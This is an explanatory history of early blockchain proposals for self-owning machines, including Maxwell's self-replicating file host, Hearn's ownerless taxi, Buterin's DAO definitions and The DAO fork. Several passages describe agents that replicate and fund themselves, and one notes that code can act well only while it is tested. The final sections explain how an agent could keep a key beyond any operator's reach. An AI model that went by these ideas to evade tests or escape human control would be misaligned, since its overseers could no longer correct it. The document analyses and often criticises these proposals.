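# Self-owning machines on blockchains: the early proposals, 2013–2016

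## What a self-owning machine is, and Mike Hearn's taxi

A self-owning machine is a program or device meant to hold its own money and have no human owner. Between 2013 and 2016, a few programmers, lawyers and artists proposed a taxi that would keep its own fares, organizations that would run on code, and a metal sculpture that would collect donations and pay for copies of itself. All depended on cryptocurrency, money that exists as entries in a shared computer record and needs no bank. Mike Hearn, a former Google engineer who had become a leading programmer of the cryptocurrency Bitcoin, presented the first of these proposals, the taxi, in Edinburgh in August 2013.

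### Money without an account holder

Bitcoin keeps its accounts on a blockchain, a shared record of transactions that many computers store and agree on without a central operator. The record assigns amounts to addresses. Each address has a private key, a secret number that lets anyone who knows it spend the money at that address. To make a payment, the holder uses the key to produce a digital signature valid only for that payment. Other computers check the signature against a matching public key, without revealing the private key. A wallet is the software or device that stores private keys and signs payments with them.

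A program can make and receive payments without giving a name. It generates a private key by drawing a large random number, and the network then handles its payments like anyone else's. US banks, however, must collect a name, an address and an identification number before opening an account, and a date of birth if the customer is an individual, according to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. The rules also cover bodies that are not legal persons, such as a civic club, but the customer is then the individual who opens the account, according to the text reproduced by BankersOnline, a site for bank staff. A taxi could perhaps have an account on those terms, but the person who opened it could also empty it.

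"Self-owning" can mean three things, which the early proposals often failed to distinguish. Control means that no human can spend the money in the machine's wallet. Title means that no person is the machine's legal owner. Self-sufficiency means that the machine survives without human help. A machine can be self-owning in one of these senses but not the others, as more familiar property shows. If a man loses the only copy of his private key, nobody controls the coins, but they are still his. An abandoned boat may have no owner, but anyone can tow it away. A weather station on a mountain can run unattended for years on a solar panel and still belong to the institute that put it there. Hearn's taxi was meant to be self-owning in the senses of control and title. It would have been self-sufficient only in a loose sense, since it would have paid mechanics and programmers for the help it needed.

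### Programs that pay rent

The idea of software that earns money to cover its own costs is older than Bitcoin. In *autonomous agents*, a message to a mailing list, the cryptographer Adam Back (1998) proposed a market in which programs would buy processor time, bandwidth and disk space from anyone with some to spare. He was thinking of remailers, which forward e-mail while hiding the sender, and of "eternity servers", meant to keep files online despite attempts to remove them. Each would become a set of agents that had to fund their own distribution. Profits could go back to an agent's creator or pay for more copies of the agent.

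Back asked his readers whether they would let such a bot run on their own systems. A useful agent had to connect to other machines, but Java, the programming language he had in mind, normally let downloaded code connect only to the server it came from. If that limit were relaxed, an agent could pay for its own computing time while it broke into a series of computers and mailed the stolen documents to its operator through a remailer. He also thought that if nobody expected the sellers of computing time to inspect all the code they ran, the operator of a controversial service could spread his risk across them, and that the market would be harder to attack the more ordinary customers it had.

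The post left open what money the agents would use. Reason's *Jerry Brito on the Coming Robotic World* recalls a fictional workaround in Daniel Suarez's thriller *Daemon* (2006), in which a program outlives its creator and spends his fortune through shell corporations it controls. After Bitcoin appeared in 2009, a program could hold money without a shell corporation. Bitcoin Wiki's *Agent* traces the first description of agents that use bitcoin to a 2011 forum post by a user called julz. The Bitcoin developer Gregory Maxwell expanded on the idea in the same discussion.

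Maxwell's example was a file-hosting program. In *StorJ* (Maxwell, 2011), a user sends enough bitcoin to cover a day's hosting and one download, then uploads a file. The program deducts charges for storage and traffic from this balance, which anyone can top up. If the balance falls below zero, the program stops downloads, and if it stays negative too long, the program deletes the file. Such a service needs little maintenance, and hosting companies that took bitcoin already let software order servers without human help. The program could therefore spend its revenue on a second server and start a copy of itself there.

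The harder part was finding new places to live. Maxwell conceded that the program would not be clever enough to work out how to install itself at an unfamiliar hosting company, so it would buy that knowledge. It would announce a request for proposals. A human would answer with an installation script and put up the full cost of starting the new copy, plus something extra. The program could not judge whether the script was honest. It would rely instead on terms that made cheating unprofitable:

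1. The parent program pays the minimum needed to start the child and runs a battery of tests on it.
2. If the child passes, the parent sends it customers, at first relaying their traffic so as to observe what the child does, later directing them to it outright. The child pays over a share of its profits.
3. If the child stops paying, or customers complain, the parent shuts it down and keeps the funds.
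4. Once the child has run well for long enough, the parent repays the human investor with interest, keeps something for itself and hands the child control of itself.

Maxwell called a child at this last stage "a full adult". Some children could also carry new application code, and over many generations the better variants would spread, although no copy would understand how to improve itself. He recognized that malicious code may detect that it is being tested and behave well until the test ends, but argued that a parent had little to lose from one bad child. That holds for a file host with a few coins, but it is less reassuring for a car. Maxwell also sketched a way for the programs to form corporations, which has more to do with legal ownership than with control.

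### Hearn's taxi

Hearn gave his talk at the Turing Festival on 23 August 2013. Drawing on Hearn's talk, Duivestein (2014) suggested in *The Future of Money* that machines with their own wallets could become a new kind of economic agent, and wondered what would be left for banks, insurers and notaries to do. In early 2015 Hearn described the scheme again in an interview for the BBC's *Could driverless cars own themselves?*, calling it a thought experiment and not something he was building.

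A ride starts on what Hearn called TradeNet, an internet marketplace that no company runs. The passenger's phone posts a location and a destination and asks for offers. Nearby driverless taxis reply with prices, which depend on how far away they are, how much fuel they have and how good their programming is. The passenger, or the phone on the passenger's behalf, chooses a taxi based on its fare, comfort and record of completed rides. On the way, the car can pay the road extra for a faster lane or a shortcut, at a price that rises with the number of other cars trying to use it. The fare goes into the car's own bitcoin wallet, which the car uses to pay for fuel, insurance and repairs.

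Hearn's cars would keep up with newer models by hiring human programmers, and he did not assume that the cars themselves would be intelligent in any strong sense. After an update, a car would run the new code on half of its pick-ups and the old code on the other half, and keep whichever did better. The Bitcoin Wiki describes a similar arrangement for agents in general, with a mediator who holds the programmer's fee and releases it only if the test succeeds. It also warns that agents are easy to cheat, because they cannot judge character or go to court. It suggests keeping bought code in a sandbox, where it cannot reach the wallet, until enough long-standing customers have reviewed it.

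Cars with money to spare could pool it and order another car from a factory. The new car would compete with the ones that paid for it, but at first it would give them a share of its profits, which Hearn compared to a "birth loan". Once it had repaid the loan, it would be independent. If demand fell, cars could park, switch themselves off and wait, or drive to another city to look for work. A car that could not earn enough would eventually run out of fuel and be, in effect, bankrupt and available for salvage.

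The BBC's explanation for using bitcoin was that banks might struggle with such a customer. Winklevoss Capital, the investment firm of Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss, made the same point in a presentation from the period, saying that computers cannot open bank accounts but can use the Bitcoin protocol. Hearn expected some people to find the cars creepy and refuse to deal with them. For others, he suggested, the cars could be very transparent business partners, since a computer can prove to an outsider which software it is running. Keeping its private key from people with physical access to it is a separate and harder problem.

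### One car's accounts

The economic case for the taxi has four steps:

1. The owner of a taxi keeps part of every fare as profit.
2. A taxi without an owner has nobody to pay that part to, and its programmers can write a low margin into its code.
3. Passengers on TradeNet can compare offers, so they will choose the cheaper car.
4. Rides therefore become cheaper, and taxis with owners must cut their fares or lose passengers.

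Hearn stated the second step most strongly. He said the programmers could have the car earn only a little extra to save for hard times, which would make it "the most moral, socially minded capitalist possible".

To illustrate how much this could save with invented numbers, suppose that a car costs $36,000, lasts six years and gives 500 rides a month. A company that owns the car wants a return of 10 percent a year on the purchase price, or $300 a month. The self-owning car got its purchase price as an interest-free birth loan from older cars, and its code aims at a reserve of $100 a month.

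| Per month (all figures invented) | Self-owning car | Company's car |
|---|---|---|
| Fares from 500 rides | $2,500 | $2,700 |
| Electricity | $500 | $500 |
| Insurance | $450 | $450 |
| Repairs and cleaning | $500 | $500 |
| Payments for road space | $250 | $250 |
| Programmers | $200 | $200 |
| Purchase price, spread over 72 months | $500, to the older cars | $500 |
| Left over | $100, in reserve | $300, to the owner |

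The self-owning car charges $5.00 a ride and the company $5.40, a modest but useful saving of about 7 percent. The lower fare also means that the car takes longer to repay its parents and the fleet grows more slowly. At $5.00, the car pays off its birth loan only in the month it wears out. By then its reserve has grown to $7,200, so five cars would have to pool their savings to order one more. If it charged the company's fare and put the whole surplus of $800 into the loan, it would be free of debt in 45 months.

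Step 2 is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the scheme. Cars are supposed to keep whichever code does better in tests, and profitable cars are supposed to finance new ones. If "better" means earning more, an update that raises fares slightly will pass the test whenever passengers accept the increase, and the cars that run it will finance more new cars than those that charge less. Competition on TradeNet might still hold fares down, but competition also holds down the fares of taxis with owners, so the lack of an owner would no longer be what makes the ride cheap.

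### Who pays for the first car

Part of the $300 that the company takes each month is a return on capital, because someone put up $36,000 that could have earned money elsewhere and might be lost. Removing the owner doesn't remove this cost. If the self-owning car had to borrow its purchase price from an investor who also wanted 10 percent, it would need $2,800 a month to keep the same reserve, or $5.60 a ride, and the company would undercut it. The saving in the table comes entirely from the interest-free loan, which the older cars could make because their own passengers had paid a little more than the rides cost.

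Cars with savings can pay for new cars, but someone else has to fund the first one. Hearn proposed using an assurance contract, a set of pledges that fall due only if together they reach a target. For example, a $36,000 taxi would need 720 people to pledge $50 each. If only 700 sign up, nobody pays. Bitcoin can enforce this without a trustee. Each backer signs a contribution to one joint payment of the full amount, and the network rejects that payment until the contributions cover it. Hearn wrote a program called Lighthouse for raising money this way. Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that took him on as a "developer in residence", presented it as all-or-nothing crowdfunding from one's own desktop with no trusted third party.

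An assurance contract removes one reason not to give, which is the fear of paying for half a taxi, but people may still be tempted to let others pay. With the invented fares above, a backer would get the $50 back in cheaper rides after 125 trips, but a neighbor who pledged nothing would save the same 40 cents on each trip. The backers provide capital and ask no direct return on it. People fund parks and free software that way, so it could work for a first car or a first dozen. It seems a weak basis for a city's transport, at least until the cars can finance one another.

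### Fleets and their owners

David Bailey, a car industry specialist at Aston Business School, gave the BBC a different objection. He thought the technology would probably arrive within 10 to 20 years, but the ownership model would not. He argued that big groups would still buy and build more cheaply, and that their fleets would out-compete individual self-owned vehicles. In the invented accounts, the company needs to save only $200 a month on running costs of $1,900, a little over a tenth, to match the self-owning car's fare and still pay its investors in full. Bulk insurance and a shared repair depot might together save that much. Self-owning cars could form buying clubs, as Hearn already imagined them doing to order new cars, but a club large enough to bargain like a fleet would need some way to make decisions, and would then start to resemble a company.

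Hearn did not really dispute the forecast. He told the BBC that Google, Uber and Lyft might well come to dominate the roads, because even decentralized technologies tend to end up with one or two big start-ups that become the leaders by spending heavily.

He and Bailey have been right about this so far. The largest American operator of driverless taxis is Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. In October 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reported that the company meant to go from 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027, with the help of $5 billion of new debt. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). That is about 125 per car, close to the 500 a month in the invented accounts. Waymo's size shows what a self-owning competitor would face, but it can't show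 that one would fail, because nobody has tried one. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) lists some of what the money has to cover besides cars: remote operators who step in when a car causes a jam, depots, and people to vacuum the cars and plug them in. Hyundai has spoken of building tens of thousands of taxis for Waymo alone.

The remote staff also matter for self-sufficiency. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that what Waymo does "is not autonomous driving", because so many people work behind the scenes. A self-owning taxi built with today's technology would have to hire such people by the minute and trust them to steer it.

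Hearn's taxi would also have to satisfy regulators. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, after several had driven into a closed construction zone and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The ban stays in place until Waymo can show that its cars handle such situations safely. That process assumes there is a company that holds permits, gathers evidence and answers letters. The taxi could pay a human to do all that, but the department might reasonably want someone it could hold responsible.

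The alternatives to fleets now under discussion would also have owners. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* notes that Tesla's Elon Musk and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, have both raised the idea of privately owned robotaxis that would earn money while their owners slept. This would spread ownership more widely, but Hearn had in mind a taxi that owned itself.

### Ruled by machines

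Hearn wanted more than cheap rides. In the BBC interview he complained that "technology and power and profit" were becoming ever more centralized, and he called the autonomous agent almost a reaction against that. If a few firms end up controlling every popular service, a service that no one can own has an appeal beyond its price.

Hearn went further in his keynote *Fight for the right to be ruled by machines*, given on 19 August 2015 at a Swedish event called The Conference. The organizers' summary describes a scenario for the next 50 years in which politics keeps getting worse, until some people conclude that only computers can be trusted with society's critical infrastructure, including cars, planes, mobile networks and legal systems. The people in charge of these systems would have to be removed. Hearn's new infrastructures were meant to take power away even from their own designers.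 In the terms used here, this is a demand about control, because it requires that no human, however well-meaning, be able to change what the machine does.

That hope was tested on Bitcoin itself the same month. Hearn and some colleagues released a version of its software that would allow larger blocks, the batches in which transactions enter the blockchain, if enough miners voted for the change. Miners are the operators whose computers add the blocks. By Hearn's account in *The resolution of the Bitcoin experiment* (2016), the campaign failed amid censorship on the main forums and attacks on computers that ran the new version. He declared Bitcoin a failure, "completely controlled by just a handful of people", and sold all his coins. His account is partisan, since he had lost the argument and was angry about it. But it raised a fair question, which De Filippi and Loveluck (2016) asked in general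 form in *The invisible politics of Bitcoin*: can technology alone resolve a network's social and political troubles? By Hearn's count, two Chinese miners held more than half of the computing power behind the blockchain, so an ownerless taxi with its savings in bitcoin would have relied on those two to let its payments through.

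## Vitalik Buterin's definitions and the test of who decides

Vitalik Buterin, a 19-year-old programmer who had co-founded *Bitcoin Magazine*, came to ownerless machines by thinking about companies. In *Bootstrapping A Decentralized Autonomous Corporation* (Buterin, 2013), he observed that two centuries of automation had replaced workers at the bottom of the company but not its managers. He asked whether automation could instead remove the managers and keep people for specialized tasks. A company's mission statement has force only as far as directors and shareholders choose to interpret it. Buterin wanted to write the mission statement in code, as a contract that would earn revenue, pay people for work and find hardware to run on.

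Daniel Larimer, a developer of the BitShares blockchain, had coined the term "decentralized autonomous corporation", or DAC, early that September. A week later Stan Larimer published the first long treatment of the idea, *Bitcoin and the Three Laws of Robotics* (Larimer, 2013), which described companies that would run without human involvement under incorruptible rules.

Buterin and the Larimers all saw Bitcoin as an early example of an autonomous corporation. Buterin described it as having 21 million shares and paying its workforce 25 bitcoins about every ten minutes. But it had almost no information about the outside world except the time. A more capable corporation would need a private key that its computers could use without any of them seeing it, so Buterin proposed splitting the key among them. It would also need facts about the world. In *Bootstrapping An Autonomous Decentralized Corporation,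 Part 2* (Buterin, 2013), he noted that a program can check for itself whether a number is prime, but not how warm it is in Berlin. The computers could vote on the temperature and lose their pay if they strayed from the majority. This fails when the voters have a stake in the answer. Suppose that Bitcoin issued more coins whenever its price rose, and that miners, who receive the new coins, reported the price. If the true price is $114 and the system accepts anything from $113 to $115, a miner does best to report $115. Once everyone does so, the accepted range moves up and the best report becomes $116, and so on until the currency collapses.

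The corporation would also have to adapt when a supplier changed its website, and replace its own code when needed. Buterin saw no way to do this without relying on humans, and paying them would be awkward because a program often cannot measure the value of the jobs it cannot do. He suggested giving shareholders votes and profits so that they would look after their investment. He called the result "software directing humans", a middle ground between artificial intelligence working alone and software tools that people direct.

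### Six definitions

By May 2014 Buterin was building Ethereum, a blockchain designed to run programs as well as record payments. Several groups were using the new terms loosely, and *DAOs, DACs, DAs and More* (Buterin, 2014) was his attempt to define them more precisely.

A *smart contract* involves two or more parties, some or all of whom put in digital assets. The contract then redistributes them by a formula, using data that nobody has at the start. In Buterin's example, A locks up $500 to pay B for a website. B gets the money if A agrees that the site is finished, and loses the claim by quitting. If they disagree, a judge rules after seven days. The number of parties must be fixed, though some may be unknown at first. An offer to sell 50 units of one asset to anyone who brings 10 of another is therefore a smart contract, but a whole exchange is not.

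An *autonomous agent* lies at the other end of the range of automation. People may have to build the hardware it runs on, but no particular human has to be involved, and none has to know that the agent exists. Buterin ranked such agents by their intelligence or versatility:

1. A computer virus copies itself from machine to machine and does little else.
2. A hosting service rents servers from a fixed list of companies and installs copies of itself on them.
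3. A better version can work out how to rent from any provider, given a link to its website, and finds new providers with a search engine.
4. A still better one upgrades its own software, or adapts to new kinds of supplier, such as people who rent out their desktop computers.
5. The next agent discovers and enters new industries.
6. A full artificial intelligence adjusts to any change in circumstances and could in theory manufacture its own hardware.

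Maxwell's file host would be at about the second step, since it had to pay humans for information about unfamiliar hosting companies. Buterin thought such agents were among the hardest things to build because they operate in a hostile environment, where a dishonest hosting company could find every copy of the service and replace it with one that cheats. In 2014 he presented the hosting service as a harmless counterpart to the virus. He has since become more critical of the idea. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026) reports that when a developer announced an AI agent that could earn, improve and replicate itself, Buterin replied "Bro, this is wrong" and objected to putting more distance between AI systems and human feedback.

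A *decentralized application* resembles a smart contract, but it has an unlimited number of participants on every side and need not involve money. Buterin's standard example was BitTorrent, which people use to share files directly between their computers. Some applications let participants build a reputation, but nobody can sell it.

Buterin defined an organization as property plus rules for who may join, who may leave and who may use the property. A *decentralized organization* (DO) puts those rules in code and enforces them on a blockchain, with the legal system playing at most a secondary role. A company with a chain of stores could become a DO, still run by humans, by recording its shares on a blockchain and letting shareholders vote there for the directors and employees.

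In Buterin's definition, a *decentralized autonomous organization* (DAO) "lives on the internet and exists autonomously", but hires people for tasks it cannot do itself. Unlike a decentralized organization (DO), it makes its own decisions. It differs from a decentralized application in having internal capital, which is valuable property it can use to reward people. Bitcoin, for example, can reward people with bitcoins, while BitTorrent has no such property. An autonomous agent may also have internal capital, but it does not need the heavy human involvement that a DAO does.

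A *decentralized autonomous corporation* (DAC) is a DAO that pays dividends, a criterion Buterin adopted from Daniel Larimer. People can profit from an ordinary DAO by working in it, but a DAC also pays those who only hold its shares. Buterin had called a bitcoin a share the year before, but it isn't one by this standard because it gives its holder no claim on profits and no vote. He admitted that the boundary was fluid, since the tokens of a successful DAO also rise in value.

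### The center and the edges

Buterin then classified these entities by whether humans or automation made the decisions at the center, and which of the two did the work at the edges.

| | Humans at the edges | Automation at the edges |
|---|---|---|
| **Automation at the center** | DAO | Artificial intelligence, including autonomous agents |
| **Humans at the center** | DO or ordinary organization | Robots, as in a factory |

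A third dimension is whether an entity has internal capital. Without it, a DAO is only a decentralized application, and an organization is a forum, such as the G8 group of governments.

Hearn's taxi belongs in the top row, but it doesn't fit neatly into either box. It hires mechanics and programmers, as a DAO would, but it does the main job itself, which is driving. A mechanic could change its tires without knowing that it had no owner, which is close to the definition of an autonomous agent.

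### A bug or a feature

Buterin found the line between a DO and a DAO the hardest to draw. Control over the information behind a decision can amount to control over the decision. If everyone who supplies data to a DAC colludes, they can get it to send all its money to their address by reporting that this pays for ten years of computing. Both kinds of organization are vulnerable to collusion, so he distinguished them by how people regard it. Collusion is a bug in a DAO but a feature in a DO, whose members are meant to join forces to get what they want, as voters do in a democracy. He compared this to the difference between a government and a gang that both tax shopkeepers, where the public accepts only the government's tax as legitimate.

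Buterin's own test case was Bitcoin in March 2013. By his account, a miner produced a block that version 0.8 of the Bitcoin software accepted and version 0.7 rejected, and the blockchain forked, or split in two. Most mining pools, in which miners combine their computing power, had upgraded and built on the new block. Most users had not upgraded and followed the other branch. The pool operators met in an internet chat room and agreed to switch to the users' branch, which spared users an upgrade. After six hours that branch overtook the other, which was abandoned, and miners lost the rewards they had earned on it.

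A majority of Bitcoin's computing power had colluded to discard valid transaction records, which is normally the worst thing that can happen to a blockchain, and the community approved. Buterin concluded that Bitcoin had behaved as a DO here. He still classified it as a DAO, "with an imperfection in its implementation of autonomy", because such episodes were rare. His classification is reasonable for ordinary days, but who can overrule the machine matters most in an emergency, and a few people in a chat room were able to overrule it in this one.

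The taxi passes the test almost by default because it has no members, so nobody has a right to band together and direct it. Mechanics who agreed to inflate their bills, or passengers who agreed to post false ratings, would be cheating it. However, the absence of members also makes "organization" an odd word for a car. Hassan and De Filippi (2021), in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization*, found that most scholars take the word to mean several people acting toward a common goal. They also quote Buterin's earlier definition from the Ethereum white paper, in which a DAO has members or shareholders with the right to spend its funds and change its code. His 2014 post would call that a DO, so "DAO" already had two opposite meanings when the most famous DAO appeared.

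### The DAO

The DAO, with a capital T, was an investment fund that ran as a set of smart contracts on Ethereum. Investors exchanged ether, Ethereum's currency, for tokens that let them vote on which projects to finance. The fund opened on 30 April 2016 and raised 11,994,260.98 ether in 28 days, about 14 percent of all the ether in existence, according to DuPont (2017). Dollar estimates range from $150 million (Hassan and De Filippi) to $250 million (DuPont), so the ether figure is more reliable.

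Despite its name, The DAO was a DO by Buterin's criterion, because it was designed to let a majority of token holders direct the money. It lost money through a flaw in its code, not through a vote. Investors could leave by splitting off their share into a "child DAO", and the code paid out the share before reducing the investor's balance. On 17 June someone exploited this with a program that requested the payment again each time it arrived, before the balance changed. Hackett (2016), in *Can This 22-year-old Coder Out-Bitcoin Bitcoin?*, put the loss at more than $50 million, nearly a third of the fund. Friendly hackers then used similar methods to move much of the rest out of reach, a rescue that Fortune (2016) called partially successful.

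Withdrawal rules kept the thief from spending the ether at once, which left a few weeks to act. The proposed remedy was a "hard fork", a change to Ethereum's rules that would take effect only if people installed new software. The Ethereum Foundation, the nonprofit behind the main software, maintained that neither it nor any other single body could decide whether to fork. Wilcke (2016) announced in *To fork or not to fork* that a poll of ether holders would set the software's default, which users could override. Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done* reported 87 percent in favor.

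The fork took place on 20 July 2016, at block 1,920,000. The record of the theft stayed in the blockchain, although the fork is often described as a rollback. The new rules added a one-time transfer, which the old rules did not allow, of about 12 million ether from the contracts of the thief and the rescuers to a refund contract. Token holders could then collect 1 ether for every 100 tokens. Roughly 85 percent of miners were on the new chain, according to *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016).

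One argument for the fork was practical, since it returned money to thousands of people and kept one thief from holding about 4 percent of all ether. Another was that the community had consented to it. In *Onward from the Hard Fork* (Buterin, 2016), Buterin justified the Foundation's support for the new chain as a commitment to "community consensus", and pointed to the poll and the software people had adopted. David Treat of the consulting firm Accenture, whom Hackett interviewed, had no particular attachment to an unchangeable ledger and expected his clients would sometimes need to make corrections.

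Opponents answered that "code is law", a slogan that covered two claims. One was that the thief had done nothing wrong. The DAO's published terms made the code on the blockchain the definitive agreement, and Bitcoin Magazine's *A Legal Analysis of the DAO Exploit and Possible Investor Rights* reproduces them. An open letter posted to the mailing list nettime (2016) relied on those terms to claim 3,641,694 ether as a rightful reward for using a feature of the code. Nobody has shown that the thief wrote the letter, and Gerard, in *The DAO*, thinks it was probably just trolling.

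The more defensible argument against the fork was that transactions on the blockchain should be final. Arvicco (2016) made this argument in *Code is Law and the Quest for Justice*, rejecting the idea that opponents of the fork sided with thieves. He argued that finality on the blockchain had nothing to do with contract or criminal law. On that view, the victims could pursue the thief in court while everyone else left the ledger unchanged. Hacking, Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016) had raised a related commercial concern on the day of the theft, asking what makes smart contracts better than paper ones if people can reverse them. Fortune also reported complaints about conflicts of interest among the fork's supporters.

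About 15 percent of the network stayed on the old chain, which became Ethereum Classic. On 13 August, its supporters published a declaration of independence (Ethereum Classic, 2016) that promised a blockchain free of third-party interference. The thief kept the coins on the old chain, but by September they traded at about $1 each, compared with $12 on the main chain. The old chain survived, and in July 2025 Ethereum Classic (2025) marked its tenth anniversary, counting from Ethereum's original launch.

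### Whose approval counts

Buterin's criterion clearly classifies The DAO but not Ethereum, the system it ran on. Miners, developers and ether holders had coordinated to override the rules. If that was legitimate, as most of them believed, Ethereum was a DO. The people who left for Ethereum Classic considered it an attack, which would make Ethereum a DAO with a bug. Both groups were judging the same code and events, so the classification depended on whose opinion counted. Buterin could appeal to the community's opinion in 2013 because the community more or less agreed at the time.

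The criterion has some merit, because people's views of what is legitimate affect what they do, and miners who expect outrage may hesitate to collude. But that protection is a custom, and it does little to settle who controls the machine's money. The fork moved about 12 million ether without permission from the contracts that held it. A self-owning machine could lose its savings the same way, even if its private key were perfectly secure. In practice, a taxi's $7,200 reserve would be too small to justify a fork, unless the taxi had done something that made people very angry.

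It may be more useful to ask how many people would have to cooperate to overrule a machine, and how long they would need. In 2013, it took pool operators in a chat room six hours to do this for Bitcoin, while Ethereum in 2016 required new software, a poll, most of the miners and 33 days. These figures are only rough guides because the two groups faced different problems, but they don't depend on whom one asks for approval.

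Neither approach establishes that a machine decides anything for itself. Some of Buterin's contemporaries argued that Bitcoin was not a DAO because it does not think. He replied that if a DAO needed that much intelligence, it would be hard to tell from an AI. That is a fair reply, but his own criterion picks out things that nobody is supposed to steer, such as a lottery drum. Rigging the draw is a bug, yet the drum makes no decisions in any interesting sense.

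### Treasuries and votes

Most organizations that called themselves DAOs after 2016 followed The DAO's model. On 19 January 2026 Buterin wrote that Ethereum needed "different and better DAOs", according to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* (2026). By then the dominant kind was a treasury that token holders controlled by voting. He granted that this design works, but called it inefficient, easy to capture and unable to fix the weaknesses of human politics. By his 2014 definitions, these organizations are decentralized organizations (DOs), with humans at the center.

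He now wants DAOs to provide better oracles, the services that supply blockchains with outside facts. This is the problem of the $114 price again. When token holders vote on the facts, an attacker never has to pay more than the tokens' total value to control the answer. If the tokens are worth $10 million and contracts holding $50 million depend on the vote, buying it could be profitable. He also wants DAOs to settle disputes over contracts such as insurance, maintain lists of trustworthy applications, raise money quickly for short projects and keep longer ones going after their founders leave.

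Buterin identified two obstacles. Governance without privacy turns into "a social game", he wrote, and people who must vote every week lose interest after the first month or so. He suggested zero-knowledge proofs for privacy, a cryptographic method that could let members show they are entitled to vote without revealing who they are. AI could reduce the number of decisions members face, but he wanted it to support human judgment rather than run the organizations. He also wanted designers to put much more work into the forums where members talk to one another.

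## How a program could keep a key that no human holds

Token holders can vote on what a treasury spends, but a machine without members needs a private key to sign its own payments. The key must be in some computer's memory while the program uses it. Whoever runs that computer can pause the program, copy the memory, find the key and take the money. A file host on a rented server would face this risk all the time, and Hearn's taxi would face it whenever it was in a garage. Unless the key can be hidden, such a machine is not self-owning in the sense of control, even if it has no legal owner.

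### Miller's objection

The computer scientist Andrew Miller raised this problem on the Bitcoin wiki on 18 August 2012, a year before Hearn's talk. Signing as Amiller (2012), he pointed out in *Talk:Agent* that an agent copying itself to rented servers must carry its key in its code. The code has to produce signatures without letting the server's operator extract the key. This requires program obfuscation, which transforms a program so that it still works but nobody can read its contents. Boaz Barak and six colleagues had proved in 2001 that no method can do this for every program.

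The proof uses a program that reveals its secret only if its input is another program that behaves exactly as it does. Someone who can only send it inputs and read the outputs has no such program to give it, but anyone who has its code, however scrambled, can use that code as the input and learn the secret.

Miller thought a reduced form of StorJ, Maxwell's file-hosting program, was still possible. It could run on a trusted computer and rent storage and bandwidth from untrusted companies, but it could not rent "execution", meaning computers on which to start new copies of itself. He found the talk of artificial life misleading and wanted the wiki's page on agents removed or heavily reworded.

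His conclusion goes further than the theorem, which rules out a method that works for all programs. It might still be possible to protect a particular signing program. He was still right in practice, because nobody in 2012 knew how to do that. Even the reduced StorJ fails the test of control, because the owner of the trusted computer could empty StorJ's wallet.

### A key inside a chip

The wiki's page on agents already described a way around the problem that relied on hardware. Some processors can run code in a protected area that the rest of the computer cannot read. They also support remote attestation, a proof, produced by a chip, of which software a distant computer is running. According to the Bitcoin Wiki, a parent program could use these features to start a child on a server it did not trust:

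1. The parent copies the child's code to the server. The child has no wallet yet.
2. The code enters the protected area and generates a private key there.
3. The chip seals the key, encrypting it so that it becomes available again only when the hardware is in the same state. The operator can store the encrypted file but not read it.
4. The chip attests that the child's code had full control of the processor when it created the key for a particular address.
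5. The parent checks the attestation and sends the first coins to that address.

Without the attestation, a dishonest operator could give the parent an address of his own. Once the child is running, the operator passes customers' payments to the protected code, along with evidence that they are in the blockchain, and submits a bill for the rent. The code checks the bill against its own records, signs a payment and returns it for him to broadcast. The wiki cited Flicker, a research project that had run short computations this way on Intel and AMD processors.

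The parent must now trust the chip. The Bitcoin Wiki described tamper-resistant chips as good enough for sums that were "not extremely large", since breaking one would take more effort than the money was worth. But a host has the machine in his own building and can work on it for as long as he likes. He also stores the child's encrypted records between sessions, so he could return an old copy that omits yesterday's payments unless the chip tracks versions.

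In 2025 and 2026, developers were running AI agents with their own wallets in protected areas of this kind, on machines rented from cloud companies. The hardware has made theft harder but has not ruled it out. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from widely used chips. In 2025 they did so by attaching inexpensive equipment to the memory of machines in their possession. Once someone has developed such an attack, repeating it on another server costs little, so even small wallets may be worth robbing.

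### Splitting the key

When Buterin proposed in 2013 to split a corporation's key among its computers, Bitcoin already had multisignature addresses, which release money only if enough key holders sign. A corporation running on a thousand computers could require 501 signatures. At about 70 bytes each, they would take up about 35 kilobytes, but Bitcoin's standard software by default rejected any transaction with a script above 10,000 bytes, a limit that left room for about 140 signatures. Multisignature addresses also don't protect other secrets, such as customers' files.

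He therefore turned to secret sharing, which splits a secret into N pieces so that any K of them recover it and fewer reveal nothing. *Secret Sharing DAOs* (Buterin, 2014) explains the method with straight lines. If the secret is 4, a randomly chosen slope, say 2, gives the line y = 2x + 4. Three computers get the line's heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 6, 8 and 10. Any two of them can reconstruct the line. The first and third shares, for example, show that it rises from 6 to 10 between x = 1 and x = 3, so its slope is 2 and its height at x = 0 is 4, the secret. One computer alone cannot do this. A fourth computer's share, 12 at x = 4, fits the line y = 2x + 4 but also y = −10x + 52, which would make the secret 52.

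To require three computers for recovery, the system uses a parabola instead of a line, and larger thresholds need more complicated curves. Real systems also calculate with remainders after division by a large prime number, because shares computed with ordinary whole numbers can reveal something about the secret. For example, if the slope is a whole number, anyone who sees the second computer's share of 8 can tell that the secret is even.

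If one person chose the key and then split it, that person could keep a copy. In Buterin's scheme, each computer draws its own random number and publishes only the matching public key. The group combines these public keys into a joint one and derives an address from it. The private key for that address never exists in one place.

The computers sign a payment using secure multiparty computation, which lets them compute on split data without any of them seeing the whole. The table adds a second secret, 5, shared on the line y = 3x + 5.

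| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 | Hidden value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First secret | 6 | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| Second secret | 8 | 11 | 14 | 5 |
| Sum of the shares | 14 | 19 | 24 | 9 |
| Product of the shares | 48 | 88 | 140 | 20 |

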